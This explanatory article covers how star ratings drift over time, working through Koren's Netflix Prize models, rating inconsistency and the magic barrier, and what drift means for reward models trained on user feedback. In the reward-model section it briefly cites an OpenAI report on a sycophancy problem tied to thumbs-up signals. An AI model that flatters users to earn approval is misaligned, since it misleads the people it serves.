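# How user ratings drift over time, and what this means for learning reward from them

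## What does a star rating record, and how can it drift?

A rating is a score that a person gives to something they have used, such as a film, a pair of shoes, a taxi ride, or an answer from a chatbot. Most platforms offer a scale of 1 to 5 stars. A thumbs-up or a heart is also a rating, on a scale with only one or two steps. Many sites ask for a short written comment as well. In the survey *Biases in online reputation systems*, Sterner (2026) uses "rating" for the number and "review", in the narrow sense, for the text.

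Rating drift is any change over time in the scores people give, whatever its cause. The same person may give a film 4 stars and a year later give an equally enjoyable one 3, and a platform's average score can rise or fall for years. Drift matters because platforms keep old ratings and use them in calculations with recent ones, usually as if a star had always meant the same thing.

### What platforms do with ratings

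Film services and shops use ratings to predict what a customer will like next. The usual technique, collaborative filtering, relies on patterns in who gave which score to what, and needs no description of the items. Yehuda Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009) gives the example of predicting a user's score for *Saving Private Ryan*. The program finds films that people tend to score similarly, perhaps other war films or other films with Tom Hanks, and checks what this user gave those. In the data that Netflix released for a public forecasting contest, 99% of the possible pairs of user and film have no rating. The method reasonably treats a high score as a sign of strong preference, but Koren warns that a user who once gave 3 stars to mean "neutral" may now give 3 stars to mean "disappointed".

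Marketplaces use ratings to rank sellers. Online buyers can seldom inspect the goods or get to know the seller, so they rely on earlier buyers' scores instead. Sterner reports from a large body of studies that sellers with more and better reviews sell more, charge more and appear higher in search results. Sites calculate a seller's score in different ways. In the online labour market that Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied in *Reputation Inflation*, employers score a freelancer from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as skills, communication and keeping to the schedule. The platform combines the six scores with fixed weights, then averages the results over all the freelancer's projects, weighting each project by its dollar value. It shows a lifetime score and, more prominently, a score for the last six months. A long-serving freelancer's lifetime score therefore averages ratings from many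 different years.

Developers also use ratings to train AI systems, usually through a reward model. They train this model on human feedback to predict how good an output is, then train a second system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this second step works for ChatGPT. The language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In an April 2025 update, one of these signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on a million examples from a chatbot's traffic to estimate the probability that a user will put a heart on a given response (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They call the heart a practical proxy and do not claim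 to optimise users' satisfaction itself.

### Satisfaction and the rating standard

The caution of Han and colleagues applies to stars as well. Satisfaction, as the word is used from here on, means how good the experience was for the rater. Nobody observes it directly. The rater turns it into a score by some rule, for instance a rough idea of how good a meal must be to earn 5 stars, and that rule is the rating standard. Written out, the rating that user *u* gives item *i* at time *t* is

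$$r(u,i,t) = g_{u,t}\big(s(u,i,t)\big) + \varepsilon(u,i,t)$$

where *s* is the satisfaction, *g* is the rating standard and *ε* is noise. Noise covers whatever is peculiar to a single rating, such as a slip of the finger. A bad mood that makes someone stingy for a whole evening belongs to *g*, since it moves all of that evening's ratings together.

The function *g* can take any form as long as more satisfaction never earns fewer stars. On a scale of whole stars, it is a step function with four cut-offs, one for each step up from 1 star to 5. Filippas and colleagues use nearly the same equation, but simplify it by treating scores as continuous and assuming that all employers share one standard at any given moment. The subscripts on *g* remove the second simplification by giving each person their own standard, which can change from one date to the next.

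Sterner's survey uses a different equation, in which an observed rating is the seller's true reputation plus an error. True reputation means the verdict that an objective reviewer would reach. This equation suits ranking sellers better than recommending films. Suppose a viewer who has grown tired of action films gives a well-made one 2 stars. The low score counts as error under Sterner's equation, because it reflects one person's taste, but under the equation above it is an accurate report of low satisfaction that the recommender should take into account.

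A rating can change just because the rater's standard has changed. For example, someone might order the same lunch from the same café twice, a year apart, and enjoy it equally both times, at 7 out of 10. The first time, they give 4 stars to anything from 6.5 up to 8.5, so the lunch gets 4 stars. Over the next year, their cut-off for 4 stars gradually rises to 7.5, perhaps because they have had some very good lunches elsewhere, so the second lunch gets 3 stars.

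The rating would also have dropped from 4 to 3 if the cut-off had stayed at 6.5 and the person's enjoyment had fallen from 7 to 6. A rating can even fall while satisfaction rises, because an improvement from 7 to 7.4 still misses the new cut-off. A shift in the standard often leaves a rating unchanged. For example, a lunch worth 8 gets 4 stars in both years. Only experiences between the old cut-off and the new one get a different score. If a fifth of this person's lunches lie in that band, the average rating falls by a fifth of a star.

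Survey researchers use the term "recalibration" for such a change in a respondent's internal standard. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who scores chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers the far worse pain of renal colic, and afterwards scores the same back pain at 3.

### Where drift comes from

A moving standard is one source of drift among several. Six are worth keeping apart, although in practice they overlap.

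- The item changes. A restaurant loses its cook, the food gets worse, and the ratings drop, as they should. A film cannot lose its cook, but people may still receive it differently later on: Koren mentions films that come back into favour because one of the actors has appeared in something new.

- Different people rate, or they rate different items. A bakery's first ratings come from regulars who love it; then a guidebook sends tourists, who find it merely good. The average drops although the bread is the same and no regular has changed his or her mind. This is a composition effect: a change in the average score because the raters or the rated items are different, though no rater has changed.

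- People find items that suit them better. Suppose one viewer enjoys comedies at 9 out of 10 and horror films at 3, and another viewer the reverse. If each watches the wrong film, average satisfaction is 3; if they swap, it is 9. The two people and the two films are the same as before, and only the pairing has improved. Better search and better recommendations can do this across a whole platform.

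- Taste changes. Koren's example is a fan of psychological thrillers who, a year later, prefers crime dramas. The old ratings were right when the viewer gave them, and they have become a poor guide to what to offer tonight.

- The standard changes, as with the lunch. This can take years or a single evening. A 2009 news article in Communications of the ACM on Koren's work observed that 4 stars can mean "great" or only "so-so", depending on the user's mood and on the other films he or she has recently seen.

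- The pressure to be kind changes. Filippas and colleagues note that on Uber and Lyft people widely regard anything below 5 stars as bad feedback. A passenger who learns this may start giving 5 stars to so-so rides, simply to avoid harming the driver, and would still tell a friend that the ride was so-so.

Composition effects deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because only some users leave ratings. Rating takes effort, as *Harvesting Ratings*, an economic model of online markets, assumes, and the share of people who do it varies widely. In the labour market Filippas and colleagues studied, 81.8% of the employers who could leave feedback did, while Han and colleagues counted a heart on about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot. When so few messages get a reaction, a small change in who reacts, or when, can change the total considerably. Another Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026),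 found that users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks an early clarifying question and press it once they have a concrete answer. If conversations grew longer over time, the share of responses with a thumbs-up could therefore fall even if users were no harder to please.

The effect can also occur within a single account. Members of a household often share one login, and Koren points out that the system then treats several people with different tastes as one user. A sudden change in the account's ratings may mean that a different member of the household has started using it.

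Kindness and the standard are harder to separate. Both belong to *g* as defined above, because both change how many stars a given satisfaction earns. They differ in what the rater privately thinks. Someone whose standard has risen thinks the lunch deserves less than before, while the passenger with the so-so ride has the same opinion as ever but no longer expresses it in the stars. Such habits may also depend on how long a person has been on a platform. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, a study of how reviewers settle into a platform's community, found that newcomers are less likely to inflate their ratings. If a platform stops attracting new reviewers, its average could therefore rise both because existing reviewers become more generous and because fewer strict newcomers arrive to offset them.

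### What a chart of averages leaves open

The usual evidence of drift is a line chart of the average rating, month by month. Let *K*(*t*) be the set of pairs of user and item for which a rating came in during month *t*. The chart plots

$$\bar r(t) = \frac{1}{|K(t)|} \sum_{(u,i) \in K(t)} r(u,i,t)$$

and every source of drift enters this one number. A change in the items or in people's tastes alters *s*. A change in who rates, or in how well people and items match, alters the set *K*(*t*). Standards and kindness alter *g*. One observed value per month cannot settle three unknowns.

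Suppose a restaurant gets 20 three-star, 60 four-star and 20 five-star ratings in June, for an average of 4.0. In December it gets 20 threes, 40 fours and 40 fives, for an average of 4.2. Perhaps the kitchen improved and twenty diners had a better evening. Perhaps twenty mildly pleased customers moved away and were replaced by twenty enthusiastic ones. Or the same diners may have had the same meals, but twenty of them now give 5 stars instead of 4, either because they have become easier to please or because they have heard that the waiter's bonus depends on it. All of these explanations produce the same counts of threes, fours and fives, so a more detailed chart of the ratings would not help tell them apart.

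If the kitchen improved, the June ratings are out of date and a ranking should give them less weight. If instead the diners became more lenient, a four from those twenty people in June means the same as a five from them in December, and discarding the June ratings would lose useful information.

Filippas and colleagues face this ambiguity on a larger scale in the labour market they study, where the average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. They group the possible causes into more satisfied raters and lower standards, and stress that both can operate together. The timing of a change narrows down the possible causes a little. A sudden jump, like the one in Netflix's average in early 2004, is unlikely to come from thousands of people slowly changing their tastes, but it could come from a better recommendation method, a reworded form or a wave of new customers.

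Collecting more ratings does not solve the problem either. Slips of the finger average out in a large sample, but a shift that affects most raters in the same direction stays in the average however many people rate. Sterner makes this point about biased reviews in general and adds that different causes can produce identical distortions.

Star ratings alone, however many are collected, cannot show how much of a change comes from satisfaction and how much from raters' standards. If everyone's satisfaction rose by one point and every cut-off also rose by one point, no rating would change. More generally, a matching change in the standards can offset any stretch or shift of the satisfaction scale, so the stars determine only the combination of *g* and *s*. To separate the two, an analyst has to assume that something stayed fixed or find a second indicator of satisfaction. Filippas and colleagues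 do the latter. They compare the public scores with employers' private feedback and the wording of their written comments, reasoning that raters have less incentive to inflate these than the public stars.

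## What did the Netflix Prize data show about how people's ratings shift?

In October 2006 Netflix, then an online film-rental company, published about 100 million of its customers' star ratings, each with its date. It offered a million dollars to the first team that could predict a further set of ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. The release included no private feedback or review text, so researchers could separate the causes of drift only by making an assumption. Yehuda Koren, a Yahoo researcher and member of the winning team, assumed that films keep their character and that their general appeal changes only slowly. On that assumption, if one user's scores suddenly drop while everyone else's scores for the same films stay the same, the change is in the user.

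### The data and the contest

The released ratings cover 17,770 films and 480,189 anonymous users. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* dates them from the end of 1999 to the end of 2005. Two other descriptions give earlier start dates, November 1999 in Koren and Bell's *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* and October 1998 in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012). On average, a user rated 208 films over about 40 different days, but five users rated more than 10,000 films each, and many rated fewer than five. Netflix altered the data slightly before release to protect its customers' privacy, deleting some ratings and changing the scores or dates of others.

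For the contest, Netflix set aside the last nine films that each user had rated, or fewer for people who had rated little, and split these ratings at random into three parts. It published one part complete and withheld the scores in the other two. Contestants sent in predictions for the withheld scores, and Netflix replied with the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u,i)} (r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui})^2}$$

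where $r_{ui}$ is the score that user *u* really gave film *i*, $\hat r_{ui}$ is the prediction and *N* is the number of predictions. Squaring makes large misses expensive. If three predictions are exactly right and a fourth is off by 2 stars, the average error is half a star, but the RMSE is 1.

Predicting each film's average score for every user gives an RMSE of 1.0540. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, reached 0.9514, and the winning entry of July 2009 reached 0.8554. After almost three years of work, the winners' error was about a fifth of a star lower than that of a very crude method, which is why contestants cared about the third decimal place. Feuerverger and colleagues think the winners came close to the best possible result with these data, partly because people do not rate consistently enough to be more predictable.

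### Letting the baseline move

Koren splits a predicted rating into a baseline, which holds the general tendencies of users and films, and an interaction, which holds the match between this user and this film. In its simplest form the baseline is

$$b_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_u$ is the user bias, or how far this user's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and $b_i$ is the same measure for the film. In Koren's example, the overall average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to be rated 0.5 above it, and a critical user called Joe tends to rate films 0.3 below it, so Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

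A fitting program finds the biases that minimize the squared error on the known ratings plus a penalty for large values. The penalty keeps a user with only three ratings from getting an extreme bias. In the Netflix data, Koren and Bell find a standard deviation of 0.41 stars for the user biases and 0.48 for the film biases, so people differ in generosity almost as much as films differ in appeal. A model with only these fixed biases has an RMSE of 0.9799.

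Koren then lets the film bias change. He divides the six years into 30 periods of roughly ten weeks and gives each film a separate correction in each period:

$$b_i(t) = b_i + b_{i,\mathrm{Bin}(t)}$$

Shorter periods would follow a film's popularity more closely but would contain too few ratings to estimate it. Many different period lengths gave about the same accuracy.

Users need something finer, because their scores can change from one day to the next, and the average user has far fewer ratings than the average film. Koren's user bias has three parts:

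$$b_u(t) = b_u + \alpha_u \cdot \mathrm{dev}_u(t) + b_{u,t}$$

$$\mathrm{dev}_u(t) = \mathrm{sign}(t - t_u)\,|t - t_u|^{0.4}$$

The first part is the user's usual bias. The second is a gradual drift, where $t_u$ is the average date of the user's ratings and $\alpha_u$ sets the drift's speed and direction. The power of 0.4 makes the drift flatten out further from the average date, so dev is about 6.3 at 100 days and only about 15.8 at 1,000 days. The third part, $b_{u,t}$, is a separate correction for each day on which the user rated anything. With 208 ratings on 40 days, the program has only about five ratings to estimate each correction, so the penalty on large values matters here.

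Koren also tried a more flexible curve for the gradual part. He placed a few control points along the user's history and averaged their values, giving the most weight to the points nearest in time. The number of points is the fourth root of the user's number of ratings, so a typical user gets about four.

The last addition concerns how widely a person spreads the stars. Users differ, *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* points out, in how much better a film must be to earn one star more. Koren multiplies the film's bias by a scale factor for the user, and lets this factor change from day to day as well:

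$$b_{ui}(t) = \mu + b_u(t) + \big(b_i + b_{i,\mathrm{Bin}(t)}\big)\cdot c_u(t)$$

In terms of the rating standard *g*, a change in $b_u(t)$ shifts all the scores up or down, and a change in $c_u(t)$ widens or narrows their spread.

Joe's rating of *Titanic* illustrates the whole calculation, with some invented numbers. Suppose the film's bias is 0.4 instead of 0.5 during the ten weeks in which he rates it. Joe is 1,000 days past his average rating date and has an $\alpha_u$ of −0.02, so his ratings have drifted down by a further 0.32 stars. That gives 3.7 + 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.32 = 3.48 stars. But his generous mood that evening adds 0.4 stars, and he is spreading his scores more widely than usual, with a scale factor of 1.5, which raises the film's 0.4 to 0.6. The final prediction is 4.08 stars.

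| What the baseline contains | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Fixed film and user biases | 0.9799 |
| Film bias changes every ten weeks | 0.9771 |
| The same, with gradual user drift (one number per user) | 0.9731 |
| The same, with gradual user drift (flexible curve) | 0.9714 |
| One-number user drift and daily corrections | 0.9605 |
| Flexible user drift and daily corrections | 0.9603 |
| One-number user drift, daily corrections and a changing scale | 0.9555 |
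| For comparison: Netflix's Cinematch | 0.9514 |

The baseline with a changing scale predicts ratings almost as accurately as Cinematch, although it contains no information about who likes which kind of film. It would be useless for making recommendations because it ranks the films almost identically for everyone.

### Good days and bad days

Changes in users matter much more than changes in films. Replacing fixed biases with the version that has one-number drift and daily corrections lowers the RMSE by 0.0194. Film changes account for 0.0028 of this, gradual user drift for 0.0040, and the daily corrections for 0.0126, or nearly two thirds. With the daily corrections included, the flexible curve lowers the RMSE by only another 0.0002. Much of the change that the curve had captured as gradual apparently came in short bursts. Koren also looked for regular patterns, such as higher scores at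 weekends or in certain seasons, and found none that improved prediction.

Corrections for particular days help to predict ratings on later days, even though the correction for a day the model has never seen is zero. In the 2010 version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren explains that the daily corrections work by cleaning the old data. If a user gives ten films 5 stars on one cheerful evening, a model without daily corrections will overestimate the user's usual generosity and may also infer a special liking for those films. Daily corrections let the model attribute most of the excess to that evening and keep a better estimate of the user's normal behaviour.

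The 0.0126 gain from the daily correction may be more than a film service would get when predicting ratings for a completely new day. Netflix split each user's last nine ratings at random, so some of the withheld ratings fall on the same day as ratings that contestants could see, and the daily correction is a direct clue to these. Koren notes that many withheld ratings have no visible rating from the same day, but he does not say how much of the gain comes from each group.

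The causes of the daily swings are also uncertain. Koren observes that the scores a user gives in one day tend to cluster around a single value. He suggests that this could be due to mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or different people using a shared account. A person's standard has changed only in the first two cases, and the data do not record who was rating. The data also contain at most one score for each user and film, so researchers cannot check whether a user would have scored the same film differently on another day, as they can in experiments with repeated ratings.

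### Letting taste move too

The interaction part of the model describes each film and each user by a list of numbers, called factors. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) illustrates this with two factors, one running from films aimed at women to films aimed at men and the other from serious to escapist. Gus, an invented viewer at the male and escapist ends, should love *Dumb and Dumber*, hate *The Color Purple* and rate *Braveheart* about average. In practice, the fitting program derives the factors from the ratings, and some have no obvious meaning.

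To get the interaction, the program multiplies each of the film's factors by the user's corresponding factor and adds the results. Suppose a film has the factors (0.8, 0.4) and a user has (0.5, −0.3). The interaction is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so the prediction is 0.28 stars above the baseline. If the user's factors later move to (−0.2, 0.5), the interaction becomes −0.16 + 0.20 = 0.04, and the prediction drops by about a quarter of a star, even though the film and the user's overall generosity haven't changed.

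Koren's complete model, timeSVD++, is

$$\hat r_{ui}(t) = \mu + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + q_i^{T}\Big(p_u(t) + |R(u)|^{-1/2}\sum_{j \in R(u)} y_j\Big)$$

The vector $q_i$ holds the film's factors and doesn't change over time, because Koren assumes that a film's character stays the same. The vector $p_u(t)$ holds the user's factors, each of which has a fixed part, a gradual drift and a daily correction, just as the user bias does. The sum at the end runs over *R(u)*, the set of films the user has rated. Each film *j* in the set adds a vector $y_j$, whatever its score, because people's choices of what to rate carry information about their tastes.

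With 200 factors, a model with neither the sum nor any time effects has an RMSE of 0.9009. Adding the sum gives SVD++ and lowers the RMSE to 0.8911. Adding time effects as well gives timeSVD++ and lowers it to 0.8799. Even with only 20 factors, timeSVD++ has an RMSE of 0.8891, lower than that of SVD++ with 200. Other contestants had noticed that ratings changed over time but had struggled to make use of it. Charles Elkan, a prize judge, told Communications of the ACM that Koren's paper was the first to give a good mathematical model of these changes.

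The drop in RMSE from 0.8911 to 0.8799 reflects changes in both biases and tastes, because Koren made them time-dependent together. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009), his account of his part of the winning entry, gives a rough idea of how much daily swings in taste contribute. It reports a version with 200 factors in which taste drifts gradually but has no daily corrections. Its RMSE is 0.8814, only slightly worse than 0.8799. The two versions also differ in other details, but modeling daily swings in taste seems to improve predictions little once general generosity can vary by the day. These swings may be small, though Koren thinks such changes are the hardest to detect because they are spread thinly over many factors.

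### How many films a user rated that day

Late in the contest, Pragmatic Theory, another group that had joined Koren's, noticed that the number of films a user rates on a given day helps to predict the scores. Koren sorted the days into broad classes by that number, roughly 1 to 6 films, 7 to 45, 46 to 308, and more, and gave every film a separate bias for each class. This lowered the baseline's RMSE from 0.9555 to 0.9278, well below Cinematch's, and improved the baseline more than all the time effects combined.

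Koren's model improved much more when it used the number of ratings a user gave that day to adjust its estimate for the film than when it used that number to adjust its estimate for the user. Some films score higher on days when a user rates many films, and others score lower. This suggests that people rating in a hurry aren't simply harsher or kinder than usual.

His explanation is that someone who rates 80 films in one sitting saw most of them long ago and rates the ones they remember. Suppose 100 people watched a popular film, and 60 liked it and would give it 5 stars, while 40 disliked it and would give it 2. The average would be 3.8. Years later, in bulk sessions, 50 of the 60 remember it as a favourite and rate it, but only 10 of the 40 remember it at all. These later ratings average 4.5, even though nobody has changed their mind or their standard. For a notoriously bad film the average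 falls instead, because the people who hated it are the ones who remember it.

This would be a composition effect, and the evidence, though indirect, fits well. If bulk sessions mainly change which people rate a film, then the count should add little to a model that already accounts for whether a user likes that sort of film. Koren found this in one of his models with interaction terms, where the count lowered the RMSE only from 0.8885 to 0.8870. He still calls the explanation a hypothesis, and notes that Netflix could check it with records that contestants never had, such as how long after watching a film the customer rated it, or whether a questionnaire had prompted the rating.

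### Why giving old ratings less weight did not help

Koren's predictions were best when old ratings counted as much as recent ones in the training data. Koren tested a common method of accounting for change in people, which reduces the weight of each rating as it ages. Across many rates of decay and two types of model, predictions consistently improved as the decay slowed, and were best with none. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* gives no figures for these trials.

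An old rating is evidence about the films as well as the person. If a user gave two films high scores in the same week of 2001, that suggests the films appeal to the same people, and it is still good evidence in 2005 even if the user no longer likes either film. It also helps predict how other users who have seen only one of the films would rate the other. Old ratings are also worth keeping because many preferences last and most users have too few ratings to discard any.

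Koren did let age count in a different place. His other main type of model, the neighbourhood model, works as in the *Saving Private Ryan* example, from the user's scores for related films:

$$\hat r_{ui}(t) = \mu + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + |R(u)|^{-1/2}\sum_{j \in R(u)} e^{-\beta_u |t - t_j|}\big((r_{uj} - b_{uj})\,w_{ij} + c_{ij}\big)$$

The number $w_{ij}$ determines how much an unusually high score for film *j* raises the prediction for film *i*, and $c_{ij}$ is the effect of having rated *j* at all, whatever the score. The exponential term weakens this influence as the time between the two ratings grows. The program estimates the rate $\beta_u$ separately for each user because some people are more constant than others. At a rate of 0.001 per day, a rating from a year earlier keeps 69% of its influence and one from five years earlier keeps 16%. Adding this decay and the moving biases lowered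 the neighbourhood model's error from 0.9002 to 0.8885.

An old rating can count for less when the program predicts a user's current ratings, and still count fully when the program learns which films belong together. Koren's finding is a reason not to discard or down-weight old training data across the board in a dataset where the typical user has left few ratings. A score from 2001 can still be a worse guide to the user's present opinion than a recent one. A company with thousands of recent ratings from every customer might also lose less accuracy by dropping the old ones.

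### The jump of early 2004

Until early 2004 the average rating in the data was about 3.4 stars. It then rose abruptly to above 3.6. Koren considers three explanations.

- Netflix got better at bringing people and films together, through improvements to Cinematch or to the website. Cinematch's suggestions led to 60% of rentals, so a better Cinematch could have had a large effect on what people watched and then rated.

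- People began to give higher scores for the same experience. Koren speculates that Netflix may have changed the words next to the stars. If 5 stars once meant "superb movie" and later meant "loved it", a film no longer had to be a masterpiece to earn them.

- New customers were easier to please. Most users in the data gave their first rating in 2004 or later, and they may have been less demanding than the film enthusiasts who had joined early.

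Koren tested whether new customers caused the rise by looking only at people who had already rated films before 2003. Their scores also rose strongly, so new customers cannot be the main cause. They may still have contributed, since he does not say whether early customers' scores rose as much as scores overall.

Koren tested the remaining two explanations by fitting a timeSVD++ model with 50 factors and tracking the average baseline and average interaction over the years. Better matching of users to films should raise the interaction, and a general shift towards higher scores should raise the baseline. The interaction began to rise in early 2004 and kept rising to the end of the data. The baseline jumped once at that time and then levelled off, and this jump was clear but smaller than the change in the interaction. Koren concludes that matching improved steadily and that something else, which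 he could not identify, raised scores generally.

The split is informative, but it does not cleanly separate satisfaction from standards. If every user became 0.1 stars more lenient overnight, the fitting program could raise either all the user biases or all the film biases by 0.1, and the predictions would be almost the same. We therefore cannot tell from the baseline alone whether a general shift came from the people or the films. A change in how people rated is likelier, because thousands of films are unlikely to have become more enjoyable in the same few weeks. The interaction can also change for reasons other than better matching. If people started to spread their scores more widely, giving higher marks to films that suited them and lower marks to those that did not, the average interaction could rise without any improvement in what Netflix recommended, because people mostly watch films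 they expect to like.

Later researchers have not settled the cause. A 2015 lecture slide from UC San Diego reproduces Koren's chart and adds "Netflix changed their interface!" without giving evidence. In 2012, Feuerverger and colleagues listed much the same possibilities as Koren and said that the cause was not known. Netflix ratings from other periods could help only to a limited extent, because the company has since replaced stars with thumbs.

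The jump looks more unusual next to MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by the research group GroupLens. GroupLens' *MovieLens Datasets Context and History* reports that the distribution of scores there stayed surprisingly consistent over 17 years, even though the site introduced half-stars and replaced a drop-down menu with clickable stars during that time. So a redesign does not have to move the average. But those changes affected the steps and look of the scale, while Koren's guess is about the meaning of the stars, which could well matter more.

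### Why older films get higher scores

The Netflix data also show that the longer a film has been around, the higher the ratings it receives. Koren measures a film's age from its first rating in the data, so a classic from the 1940s can count as new.

Older films may be better, in which case the baseline should rise with age. Or people may choose older films more carefully: many people will watch a new release because everyone is talking about it, but will pick a five-year-old film only if it looks like something they'd enjoy. In that case, the interaction between viewer and film should rise with age.

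Koren made the same split as before. The interaction rose almost in a straight line over the whole range of film ages, while the baseline stayed nearly flat except for a rise between 1,000 and 1,500 days. He suspected that this rise reflected the 2004 jump. The jump came about 1,500 days after the first rating in the data, so any rating given to a film more than 1,500 days old must date from after the jump. Ratings of younger films come from both before and after it, and the share from after grows with the film's age.

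Koren therefore repeated the analysis on only the roughly 44 million ratings of films older than 1,500 days. These all come from the period of higher scores, so the jump could not distort the comparison. The baseline did not increase with age, but the interaction and the raw scores still rose. He takes this to support more careful choice, rather than better films, as the explanation for the rise.

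His later result on bulk rating suggests that people who disliked a film may forget it, while those who loved it still rate it years afterwards. The interaction would then rise with a film's age even if viewers chose old films no more carefully than new ones. The Netflix data do not record when people watched the films, so they cannot separate careful choice of films from selective rating. In both cases, scores rise because the people who leave them are better matched to the films, not necessarily because individual viewers have become more generous towards old films.

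### Later models

*Recommendation Algorithms* (2026), a comparative study of film recommendation, still uses the same 100 million ratings as test data. Methods for handling time have advanced since Koren's, which describe past drift but don't try to forecast it. When his model predicts ratings for a new day, it sets the daily corrections to zero and uses only its remaining terms.

Wu, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Recommender Networks*, object that such models react to changes only after they have happened. They use a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network with a memory, to follow the sequence of events for each user and each film and to predict how both will change. Such a network may correctly predict that a user's scores will fall next month, but we cannot tell from that prediction whether the user's taste is moving away from the films on offer or the user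 is becoming stricter about films in general.

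## Does the same person give the same item the same rating twice?

The Netflix data contain no repeated ratings, but some researchers have asked people to rate the same thing again. Others have followed the same judges or reviewers for years as they rated new things. People often change their scores, but this doesn't necessarily mean their standards have changed. The cause may instead be chance, a faded memory, a number shown on the screen or a change in taste.

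### Rating the same film again

In one experiment for *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked 212 people on the film site MovieLens to re-rate 40 films they had already given 2, 3 or 4 stars. The new rating matched the old one in only 60% of cases, according to a summary in *Tensor-based Collaborative Filtering With Smooth Ratings Scale* (Marin, Makhneva and colleagues, 2022). Lecture slides from the University of Michigan call the same 60% "fairly high".

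Both readings are reasonable. People choosing at random among 2, 3 and 4 stars would match their old scores only a third of the time, but agreement can be 60% even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a viewer gives a film their usual score three times out of four, and otherwise gives one star more or one star less, equally often. Two of this viewer's ratings will match 59% of the time, even though the viewer's opinion and standard have stayed the same.

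The 60% probably understates how stable ratings are in general, because the experiment left out scores at both ends of the scale. In a 2009 follow-up that Marin and colleagues also describe, Amatriain and colleagues found that ratings of 2 and 3 stars were the most likely to change, often within a few weeks. One likely reason is that a small change in mood can move a middling film across the cut-off for a higher or lower rating. A film that the viewer adores lies far above the cut-off for 5 stars, so a slightly worse mood leaves its score unchanged and a better mood cannot raise it. Ratings of 1 and 5 could therefore be more stable even if people are no surer of them.

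In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) recruited 67 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland through a crowdsourcing platform and had them rate trailers for films and television shows in five rounds. Each person saw ten trailers, but the researchers recorded the scores for only five. The other five were included to make it harder for people to remember their earlier answers. This gave 335 pairs of person and trailer, with five scores each.

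Participants changed their score at least once in 213 of the 335 participant-trailer pairs. They gave two different scores in about half of all pairs and three or more in about 15%. The share of participants who varied their score ranged from half for the most consistently rated trailer to nine in ten for the least consistently rated.

Five ratings give people more chances to deviate than a single repetition does, so these figures would look worse than Cosley's even if the raters were equally consistent. The invented viewer who gives the usual score three times out of four would give five identical scores only 24% of the time. The trailer raters did so in about 36% of pairs. They may have been a little steadier than the MovieLens users, or a few very consistent people may have raised the figure. Some may also have remembered their earlier answers despite the distractors.

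### The magic barrier

If people do not repeat their own ratings exactly, no program can predict those ratings exactly. Researchers call this limit the magic barrier. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, a user study on a commercial film site, describes it as the lowest error we can expect from any recommendation algorithm.

For the RMSE, the best possible prediction is the average score that a person would give an item over many repetitions. What remains is the scatter around that average. If $\sigma_{ui}^2$ is the variance of user *u*'s repeated ratings of item *i*, and *N* is the number of pairs of user and item, the barrier is approximately

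$$\text{MB} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u,i)} \sigma_{ui}^2}$$

Suppose Anna rates a film five times and gives it 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 stars. The best single prediction is 4. It is wrong by one star twice and right three times, so the average squared error is 2/5 = 0.4 and the RMSE is 0.63. Ben gives the film 4 stars all five times, so predicting 4 is always right for him. For both viewers together, the average squared error is 0.2 and the RMSE is 0.45. This is the barrier, because even the best possible prediction for each viewer leaves this much error.

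Jasberg and Sizov get a barrier of about 0.733 stars from their trailers, but they calculate it only from the 213 pairs in which the score varied. Including the 122 constant pairs, which have a variance of zero, lowers the barrier to about 0.58. A second correction raises it to about 0.65. The paper divides the squared deviations by five, which understates the true variance by a fifth because five scores always lie closer to their own average than to the person's long-run average.

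They then use the trailer raters' inconsistency to estimate a barrier of 0.6687 for the Netflix Prize. They put the winner's error at 0.8567 and conclude that about a fifth of it could still have been removed. Feuerverger and colleagues, by contrast, thought the winners had come close to the best possible result.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. The barrier applies to an imaginary program that knows every user's long-run average for every film, which no program can learn from the 208 ratings that a typical Netflix user left. Applying the trailer result to Netflix is also a large step, since 67 people rating trailers may be more or less consistent than half a million customers rating whole films over six years. Koren's daily corrections suggest that Netflix users' scores moved a good deal from day to day. If the trailer experiment missed such swings, the true barrier for Netflix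 is higher than 0.6687.

Inconsistent ratings also make it harder to tell which of two good systems is better. Jasberg and Sizov calculated the errors of three artificial recommenders for each round of their experiment. Although the same people rated the same trailers each time, the ranking of the three changed between rounds, and one recommender could come out either best or worst. This random variation shrinks quickly as ratings accumulate. For the 2.8 million withheld Netflix ratings, they estimated the standard deviation of the barrier to be only 0.0007 stars.

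For a study of drift, the main weakness of the barrier is that the variance ignores the order of the ratings, so a high barrier can reflect drift as well as noise. If a viewer rates the same film once a year and gives it 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 stars, the variance is 0.56, as it would be for the same scores in any other order. But listed by date, the scores look like a steady rise, and a program that used the dates could predict them better than the barrier allows.

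### Telling noise from drift

The share of scores that change is a poor measure of drift because it ignores the direction of the changes. Suppose people re-rate 100 films and change 40 of the scores by one star. If 20 go up and 20 go down, the average stays the same. If 25 go up and 15 go down, the average rises by a tenth of a star. Agreement is 60% in both cases, but only the second suggests that people have become more generous.

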